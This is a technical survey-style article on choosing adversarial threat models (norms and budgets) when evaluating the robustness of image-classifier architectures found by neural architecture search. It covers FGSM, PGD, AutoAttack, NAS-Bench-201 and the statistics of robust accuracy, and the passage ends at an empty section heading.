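# Choosing the Adversarial Threat Model When Testing the Robustness of Searched Neural Architectures

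## Threat models, attacks and searched architectures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have studied such examples mostly in neural networks that classify images, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of such networks by having a program choose from a defined set of candidates. Since about 2019, some researchers have used NAS to look for designs that stay accurate when an attacker alters the images. How well a design does in such a test depends on the threat model, the rule researchers must choose for how much the attacker may alter.

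### What the attacker may change

Let x be an image written as a list of numbers and y its correct class. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, call a list of changes δ a successful adversarial perturbation if the highest score at x + δ belongs to some class other than y and δ lies in an allowed set. In most of the literature that set is

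{δ : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε}

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed. Every number in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image.

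Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, making 3,072 values in all. The file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales it to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker change every stored value at once, each independently by up to 8. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. Some papers leave the pixels unscaled and write ε = 8 for the same budget.

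The budget stops at 8 because every image within it is meant to still deserve its original label, as Croce and colleagues put it. The definition doesn't guarantee that a given budget achieves this.

A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients (how each score responds to each input number). In the black-box settings, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores or, in a stricter version, only the predicted class. Robustness figures for searched architectures are usually white-box unless otherwise stated.

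### Attacks, certificates and the true value between them

The threat model defines a set, and an attack is an algorithm that looks for something harmful inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, drew this line clearly: first specify the perturbations a network should resist, then treat every attack as one attempt to solve the maximisation problem

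max L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class. Their own CIFAR-10 network shows why the line matters. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 throughout, it scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Neither the network nor the threat model changed between those three figures.

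Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations. If it finds one that causes a misclassification, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a given network's prediction for a given image. A correctly classified image with a certificate is robust, but one without a certificate may be robust too, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound.

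The upper bound on robust accuracy from an attack is occasionally close to the certified lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a network for MNIST (handwritten digits) at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its designers had trained it for certification and verified a lower bound of 93.32%, so the two bounds are only 0.64 points apart. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and certified bounds are often well below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. Nearly every score in this field is an upper bound from an attack.

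### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each input may move by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every one of them by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then shifts by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 this is about 96 times the average weight, although no single number has moved by more than 3% of its range. A deep network is not linear, but over short distances the gradient of the loss can stand in for the weights, and this gives

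x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM costs one gradient and spends the whole budget in one step. Where the loss curves, that step may miss.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed set. For ℓ∞, the projection clips any value more than ε from its original back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the set. Their seven-step version, PGD-7, uses steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, enough to reach the edge of the set and then move along it. Attacks called PGD can differ in step count and objective. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, also ran PGD, but with forty steps, and pushed the image towards the class the network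 ranks as least likely.

Both attacks double as training tools. Standard training lowers the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked ones, which Mądry and colleagues write as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with θ for the network's weights. In practice each training batch first goes through an attack, and the weights then adjust to the result. The inner maximum needs a norm and a budget before training can begin, so the choice of threat model shapes the network long before anyone tests it. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found a catch in that approach: at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to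 handle FGSM's narrow range of outputs and showed no robustness at all against PGD.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Poorly chosen PGD settings make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers do not have to choose those settings. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed parameters, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the network misclassify.

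The first part is APGD, a PGD that adjusts its own step size. It adds some momentum to the plain update:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The step size starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed set, and the algorithm checks at fixed iterations whether to halve it. In a run of 100 iterations, these checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long early period for exploring and shorter later ones for refining. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point found.

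This first run uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, which has a known weakness. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 produces this effect without changing a single prediction. The second part of AutoAttack therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw class scores). With s(y) for the score of the correct class and s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ s₄ for the highest scores in order,

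DLR = −( s(y) − highest other score ) / ( s₁ − s₃ )

Rescaling all the scores, or adding a constant to them, leaves the ratio as it was. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which aims at one chosen wrong class t:

DLR toward t = −( s(y) − s(t) ) / ( s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2 )

and repeats it for nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all the wrong ones. The gain can be enormous. One network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still scored 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy; under the targeted ratio it scored 41.16%.

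FAB, the third part, asks a different question: how small can a successful perturbation be? Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary between the correct class c and another class l by a flat surface through a linear expansion of the scores at the current point. The distance to that surface is

| s(l) − s(c) | / ‖ ∇s(l) − ∇s(c) ‖q , with 1/p + 1/q = 1

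The algorithm computes the shortest move δ from the current point x to the surface, and the shortest move δ₀ from the original image x₀, and blends the two:

x ← clip( (1 − λ)(x + τδ) + λ(x₀ + τδ₀) )

The factor τ ≥ 1 makes the step overshoot slightly to cross the boundary. The weight λ grows with the distance of x from the surface, up to a cap, and pulls the search back towards the original. Once x has crossed, a backward step x ← 0.1 x₀ + 0.9 x brings it nearer to x₀, and the process repeats, moving along the boundary towards the closest point. Since FAB returns a distance for each image, one run gives an accuracy for every ε under that norm, whereas PGD needs a new run for each ε. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB, again with nine target classes.

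The last part needs no gradients. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, is a random search that reads only the scores. For ℓ∞ it starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. At each turn it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and computes the margin

s(y) − highest other score

Square Attack modifies square regions of an image and keeps each change only if it lowers the margin. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image. A white-box threat model permits this attack because an attacker who has the whole network can ignore most of it, which is sometimes more effective. On one defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples and targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

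AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the attacks run separately left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they left 44.04%, because they do not all break the same images. The previously reported figure was 47.04%. Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its designers recommend it as a minimum test, but a fixed procedure removes one source of difference between papers.

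### Architecture search and the NAS-Bench-201 cell

An architecture search starts with a search space, which defines the possible designs. A search strategy chooses among them by evolution, reinforcement learning, random sampling or gradient methods. The researcher then usually retrains the chosen design from scratch, because its weights during the search were only provisional.

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced RobNet, used one-shot search to look for robust architectures. One-shot search trains a single large network, the supernet, that contains every candidate as a sub-network. For each batch of images, the researchers switched off a random part of the supernet and trained the rest on adversarial examples. They then drew 1,000 candidates with their inherited weights, gave each three more rounds of adversarial training, and measured its accuracy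 under PGD. These accuracies matter mainly for ranking the candidates, and one-shot methods assume that the order stays roughly the same when each candidate is trained alone.

Comparing searches is hard if each paper has its own search space and its own training settings. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, responded with a space small enough to train in full. Every network in it has the same skeleton: an initial convolution, three stages of five identical cells with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and a final classifying layer. Only the cell varies. It has four nodes, each holding a set of intermediate image features, and an edge from every earlier node to every later one, six edges in all. Each edge carries one of five operations:

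- zero, which removes the edge
- skip, which copies the features unchanged
- a 1×1 convolution
- a 3×3 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling

Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 encodings, but many describe the same network. For example, if the second node's only input is a skip from the first, the two nodes hold identical features, and a convolution leaving one is equivalent to the same convolution leaving the other. Jung and colleagues, who later attacked every network in the space, count 6,466 distinct architectures. Dong and Yang trained all of them with the same standard recipe, 200 passes over clean images.

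### Where a norm and a budget enter

A study of robust architectures can need a norm and a budget at four points, and nothing forces the four to agree.

1. The attack used during the search. A search for robustness has to measure it somehow, and Guo and colleagues did so by running PGD against the candidates, both while training the supernet and while ranking.
2. Adversarial training of the chosen network. Guo and colleagues trained the RobNets and the hand-designed rivals alike with PGD-7. The NAS-Bench-201 networks skip this point.
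3. The final test, which for RobNet on CIFAR-10 meant several ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.
4. The comparison with other papers' figures. A borrowed number brings its own threat model along. Small mismatches are easy to overlook: some CIFAR-10 papers use 8/255 and others 0.031, about 1% less, and Croce and Hein list the two groups separately.

A robustness score therefore depends on the architecture, the training recipe, the threat model and the attack. Guo and colleagues held the recipe and the threat model fixed, so their results show the effects of the architecture and the attack. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 and DenseNet-121 are the hand-designed networks.

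| Architecture | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.38 | 49.81 | 45.60 | 45.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 86.43 | 53.57 | 47.10 | 46.90 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.72 | 54.14 | 47.93 | 47.46 |
| RobNet-small | 78.05 | 53.93 | 48.32 | 48.07 |
| RobNet-free | 82.79 | 58.38 | 52.74 | 52.57 |

The architectures differ in accuracy by up to about 7.5 points under the strongest attack. Each one loses between 4.7 and 6.7 points when the attack changes from FGSM to 100-step PGD. A reader who compared one paper's FGSM figure with another's PGD figure could therefore easily mistake the effect of the attack for a difference between architectures.

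The training recipe can affect robust accuracy far more than the architecture or the threat model. One MNIST design of Mądry and colleagues had 6.4% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.3 after standard training, and 95.6% after adversarial training. The threat model also matters. When Croce and Hein tested a classifier called JEM-10 with AutoAttack, its accuracy fell from 47.97% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to 9.92% at 8/255.

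Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. A defence that Zhang and Xu published in 2020 scored 71.40% under APGD with cross-entropy, nearly 27 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. But under the full AutoAttack it scored 36.45%, more than 7 points below that network.

### How precise the percentages are

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. If we treat them as a random sample of similar images, an accuracy p measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With all 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, so a 95% interval extends about one point either way. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points. With 1,000 images, the number Croce and Hein used for ImageNet, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 points.

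For two networks with accuracy near 50%, tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points. Robustness papers normally test both networks on the same images, which reduces this error because images that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If the first network alone is right on b of n images and the second alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/n, and when b and c are close its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. With 10,000 images, that is 0.32 points if the networks disagree on 1,000 of them and 0.2 points if they disagree on 400.

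In the table above, DenseNet-121 leads RobNet-small by 0.21 points under FGSM but trails it by 0.61 points under 100-step PGD. If the two networks were tested on separate samples of images, neither gap would be distinguishable from sampling error. On shared images the second gap might be, depending on how many images the networks disagree about, which the overall percentages don't show. Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs, or the difference between an attack's upper bound and the true robust accuracy, which more test images would not reduce.

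## What the mathematics of norms implies for the choice

Some consequences of choosing a norm and a budget follow from geometry alone. If one set of allowed perturbations contains another, a network's exact robust accuracy is never higher under the larger set, because the attacker can still use every perturbation in the smaller one. Geometry alone does not guarantee an ordering when neither set contains the other, as with the two usual choices for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5 (the pair that RobustBench fixed).

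### Which set contains which

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, or 127.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

Smaller sets do fit inside. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers every ℓ2 perturbation only up to a length of 8/255, about 0.031. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, gives the general condition under which neither set contains the other. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it is

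√d · ε∞ > ε₂ > ε∞

With the usual budgets, this inequality becomes 1.74 > 0.5 > 0.031, so either budget could change considerably before one set contained the other.

When one perturbation set contains another, an attack's upper bound on robust accuracy carries over from the inner set to the outer one, while a proof of robustness carries over from the outer set to the inner one. For instance, an adversarial example found at ℓ∞ 2.3/255 is also an adversarial example at ℓ2 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) applies the inference for proofs to randomized smoothing, which certifies a network's average behaviour under random noise. Its certificates for an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 on CIFAR-10 also hold for ℓ∞ at 2/255. Covering 8/255 in the same way takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.739. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021)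 cites a network with a certified accuracy of 24% at 1.75 and a clean accuracy of 53%. At 16/255, randomized smoothing certifies only 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Certifying through ℓ2 lowers the certified accuracy because the network must withstand many perturbations that no ℓ∞ attacker could make.

Guarantees under two norms can also imply something about a third. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose someone has proved a network robust both to ℓ1 perturbations up to 12 and to ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255. The shortest perturbation outside both sets moves one value just past 8/255 and spreads the rest of the 12 evenly over the other 3,071 values, which gives it an ℓ2 length of about 0.22. The two proofs therefore cover ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.22 but not up to 0.5. They cover more for a linear classifier, because one that withstands two perturbations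 also withstands every weighted average of them. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) derives the resulting radius, which is about 0.61 with these budgets. A deep network is not linear over such distances, so for most networks the two proofs guarantee only the 0.22 radius.

### The first-order rule

Containment concerns the allowed sets and ignores the network. A little more is derivable from the network's gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image x. For a small perturbation,

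L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

and the attacker wants to make g · δ as large as the budget permits. Under ℓ∞ the best choice is the FGSM step, which gains ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, its ℓ1 norm. Under ℓ2 the best perturbation points along g itself and gains ε times the ℓ2 norm of g; by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no perturbation of length ε can do better. In general

max of g · δ over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε = ε ‖g‖q , with 1/p + 1/q = 1

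where ‖·‖q is the dual norm of ‖·‖p. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, built their analysis on this rule.

The rule alone shows how changing the norm can reverse a ranking. For example, two networks could have the same loss on the same image but different gradients. Network A's gradient has one entry of 4, network B's has sixteen entries of 0.5, and all other entries are zero.

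| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 4 | 8 |
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Worst loss increase, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Worst loss increase, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Network B is twice as vulnerable as the other network under ℓ∞ but half as vulnerable under ℓ2. Changing the two budgets cannot remove this reversal, because each budget multiplies both networks' figures by the same number.

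The effect of the choice of norm depends on how widely each gradient spreads over the image, which the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ measures. The ratio is 1 for a gradient with a single non-zero entry and √d for one whose entries all have the same magnitude, so on CIFAR-10 it ranges from 1 to 55.4. If two networks have the same ratio, the first-order rule ranks them the same way under both norms. For a given network, the two usual threat models do equal first-order damage at a ratio of 0.5 ÷ (8/255) ≈ 16, and the ℓ∞ attack does more above that. A ratio of 16 corresponds to a gradient spread evenly over about 254 of the 3,072 values. A gradient with normally distributed entries has a ratio of about 44, so the ℓ∞ attack does nearly three times as much first-order damage as the ℓ₂ attack.

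Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured both norms on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with several defences at many strengths. The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms lay almost exactly on a straight line whatever the defence, and training against one norm also protected against the other. That makes reversals look less likely than the table suggests. But all these networks shared one architecture, a stack of six convolutions, so the experiment didn't test whether different architectures lie on the same line, which is what matters for a search.

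### From loss to distance

A larger loss does not always mean a misclassification. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that causes one has size m/‖w‖q, where m is the margin by which the correct class leads and w is the gradient of that margin. FAB applies the same formula at each step. If networks A and B were linear, with the entries above as their w and a margin of 1, A would fail at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and B at 0.125. Under ℓ2, A would fail at 0.25 and B at 0.5.

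*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) concludes from this formula that, for any one linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every image's distance by the same constant. A plot of accuracy against budget therefore only stretches or shrinks horizontally. But the constant can differ between linear classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) constructs a pair whose plots cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

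When the boundary is curved, the shape of the accuracy curve can also change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues took a parabola as the boundary between two classes in the plane and placed points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. Under ℓ2, accuracy stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, then drops straight to zero. Under ℓ∞, the same points lie at various distances from the boundary, so accuracy falls in steps. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that in general no single boundary is optimally robust in every norm. In its example, a classifier with the best possible ℓ∞ boundary has ℓ2 adversarial examples at a distance that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

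### Where the approximation fails

The first-order rule is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations, and at a finite budget the curvature of the loss may matter more than its slope. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the slope dominated in their experiments. But their test attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5% and 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255 and 0.2/255, and the usual budget of 8/255 is about six times the larger one.

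Evidence from searched architectures suggests a limit somewhere in between. Jung and colleagues scored every NAS-Bench-201 network by the size of its Jacobian (the table of gradients of all the class scores), which is a first-order measure. The scores agreed well with the robustness ranking under FGSM, also a first-order method, and under the stronger attacks at small budgets. At larger budgets the agreement broke down, most of all for APGD. A search that saves compute by measuring gradient size instead of running an attack is therefore more reliable at 1/255 than at 8/255.

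The rule can also fail at small budgets. It predicts no damage when a very confident network's gradient rounds to zero, although a nearby image may well cross the boundary. Rescaling the scores changes the gradient but not the predictions, so comparing two networks by gradient norm is fair only if their scores are on a similar scale. The derivation also leaves out the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In the example above, the best ℓ2 attack on network A changes one value by 0.5, which is impossible if the change would push that value outside this range.

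### Image size

Every conversion between norms depends on d, the number of values in the image, so a fixed ε in one norm converts to different bounds in another for images of different sizes. In the table, d includes three colour values per pixel.

| Image | d | Longest ℓ2 length at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Largest ℓ∞ budget inside ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 768 | 0.87 | 4.6/255 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
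| 224×224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 4.6 grey levels across a whole 16×16 image, but only a third of a level across a 224×224 image. To keep the typical change per value constant, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale the budget as ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), where d is the number of input values, so the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to √d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) follows this rule in an experiment with three input sizes, increasing the ℓ2 radius from 0.435 to 0.6525 and then 0.87.

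An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, but the strength of the attack it allows can still depend on image size. RobustBench applies 4/255 to every ImageNet network whatever its input resolution, though Croce and colleagues concede that the attacker's search space is then "not fully comparable" across defences. Suppose someone enlarges a 16×16 image to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 14×14 block. The attacker can copy any ℓ∞ perturbation of the small image to the large one with the same ε, and can also vary the 196 pixels in each block independently, so the larger image allows an attack at least as strong.

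How much stronger depends on the network. The linear model behind FGSM suggests that the damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the average weight stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the usual random starting weights shrink like 1/√d, so the damage grows like d/√d = √d. It doubles from 16×16 to 32×32 and grows by a factor of 7 from 32×32 to 224×224. They proved the same growth for a wide class of networks at the start of training, regardless of how the layers connect.

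To test whether the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grows like √d after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal parameter counts at each size. The growth persisted after standard training. Adversarial training reduced it and, when strong enough, removed it, but also lowered accuracy.

The theorem's result is independent of architecture only in order of magnitude and at initialisation, so architectures may still differ in robustness by constant factors or after training. The theorem also doesn't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling is another exception, since a layer that averages non-overlapping groups of *a* values cuts the gradient by a factor of √*a* in theory. In the experiments, networks with such pooling layers were more robust than the alternatives, though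 by less than the theory predicts. NAS-Bench-201 includes both skip connections and average pooling among its five operations, but its pooling windows overlap, so the theorem doesn't give the size of the effect there.

The mathematics of norms doesn't determine whether a network for large images scores higher or lower than one for small images, because larger images also contain more detail for the network to use. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of large networks rose with test resolution up to 256×256, although the attacker had more values to alter. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that defended networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did better with larger inputs at small ε but lost accuracy faster as ε grew. The most robust architecture can also change with resolution. In one of the three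 image tasks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), where the most robust networks were adversarially trained, the best was a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels per side but an EfficientNet at 256. Rankings on the 16×16 ImageNet images of NAS-Bench-201 therefore can't stand in for rankings at 224×224, even at the same ε.

### Normalised pixel values

Many networks receive normalised images: the program subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation σ, which is often about 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the size of a perturbation, but dividing by σ does, so

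ε in pixel units = σ × ε in normalised units

With σ = 0.2, a budget of 8/255 in pixel units becomes about 0.157 in normalised units. An attack that applies 0.031 directly to the normalised values has a budget of only about 1.6/255 in pixel units, and the network will look far more robust than it is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state their training strengths in normalised units and warn readers to multiply by 0.2 to get pixel units. The strength at which enlarging the images nearly stopped having an effect, 0.0005, is about 0.0001 in pixel units.

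If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, a single ε in normalised units gives each channel a slightly different budget in pixel units, so no single pixel-unit ε describes the set exactly. Some programs scale pixels to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the range and turns the usual budget of 8/255 into 16/255.

### Why two curves can cross

For each image, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, with r = 0 if the network is already wrong. Exact robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with r greater than ε. This share equals clean accuracy at ε = 0, and it never rises as ε grows because a larger ε can only remove images from it. Measured robust accuracy can rise because an attack may search a larger set less effectively, so a rise is a sign that the attack is failing.

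The curves of two networks can cross, because each depends on how that network's distances are distributed. Suppose network C classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, 60 of them with r = 2/255 and 30 with r = 10/255, while network D classifies 80 correctly, all with r = 6/255. C leads by 90% to 80% at a budget of 1/255, D leads by 80% to 30% at 4/255, and C leads again by 30% to zero at 8/255. Risse and colleagues proved that the lead can change any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and worse at every budget on the second.

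Their measurements show that crossings also occur in practice. They compared published CIFAR-10 networks that shared one small convolutional architecture but were trained differently. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, an adversarially trained network led with 62% accuracy, while one trained on a provable bound on its worst-case loss had 57%. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had 32% and the other had 43%. At 8/255, the figures were 8% and 27%, and the adversarially trained network was the worst of the four robustly trained networks. These results are evidence about training recipes, since the architecture was fixed, but the same mathematics applies to two architectures trained with one recipe.

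Plotting accuracy against the full range of perturbation budgets avoids having to choose one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve to the budget where accuracy reaches 0%, and one run of FAB is enough to produce the whole curve. But when Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 reported results at a single budget and only five examined a wide range.

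### Budgets too small or too large to rank

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and at a very small ε it is lower only by the few images with r just above zero. If the architectures in a search space differ by ten points in clean accuracy and the attack removes about one point from each, the robust ranking is nearly the same as the clean ranking. The smallest budget Jung and colleagues use, 0.1/255, is a tenth of one grey level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store. A search that optimised robust accuracy at such a budget would mostly optimise clean accuracy.

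Every network must fail when the budget is large enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A network assigns that grey image to a single class, so its robust accuracy is at most 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. Some loss is unavoidable at smaller budgets too. Risse and colleagues found that the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.27 apart under ℓ∞. With a budget of at least half that distance, about 34/255, an attacker can move both images to their midpoint, and no network can classify both correctly. This argument doesn't apply at 8/255, so near-zero scores there would be due to the networks.

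The robust accuracy of networks with standard training often reaches zero well before 34/255, which leaves few or no images by which to rank them. If two architectures still classify 0.3% and 0.1% of 10,000 test images correctly, the comparison depends on the 30 and 10 images with the largest distances to an adversarial example, and it ignores whether the other images failed at 1/255 or at 7/255. The difference may exceed sampling error, because sampling error is also small near zero. But accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a slightly better attack might have found the last 40 adversarial examples.

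## What architecture-search papers chose and why

Researchers who search for robust architectures have mostly tested them under ℓ∞ at 8/255 and usually justify that choice in a clause or not at all. The fullest argument about which perturbations to allow comes from one of the earliest papers, which used a different threat model.

### A search with two norms and four thresholds

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, bred network designs by mutation and selection. They pointed out that a search scored at one threshold may find designs that resist attacks at that threshold, without showing whether they resist attacks at other thresholds or under other norms. In their view, each norm tests a different kind of robustness: ℓ∞ attacks spread over the whole image, ℓ0 attacks concentrate on a few points, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks mix the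 two. They also wanted the search to reward partial robustness of any kind so that later generations could build on it. Their score therefore covered ℓ0 and ℓ∞, each at thresholds of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The ℓ0 threshold counts pixels, so a threshold of 10 lets an attacker change up to 30 colour values.

Attacking every candidate would have been too slow, so the search tested candidates on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. Two black-box optimisation methods had produced these by attacking four other systems: a capsule network, a ResNet, a ResNet with adversarial training, and a ResNet with feature squeezing (a defence that coarsens the image). A candidate's fitness was its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on the stored examples.

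The pool weights the threat models unequally. It holds 1,648 ℓ0 examples and 1,164 ℓ∞ examples. Across both, 1,065 examples are at the highest threshold, 10, and only 228 are at the lowest, 1, so getting every example right at threshold 10 counts nearly five times as much as doing so at threshold 1. About 79% of the examples came from attacks on ResNets, so a design might score well partly because it is unlike a ResNet.

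The evolved network misclassified 42% of the stored examples, against 75% and 82% for networks from two existing search methods adapted to the same fitness. Kotyan and Vargas gave the most careful reason for their threat model, but they tested it with one of the weakest attacks, using examples made to fool other networks. An attack on the evolved network itself would probably have found many more errors, so its 58% accuracy on the stored examples is a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) likewise argued in *On Adversarial Robustness* that examples fixed in advance don't reflect a model's true robustness.

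### How the PGD-7 recipe spread

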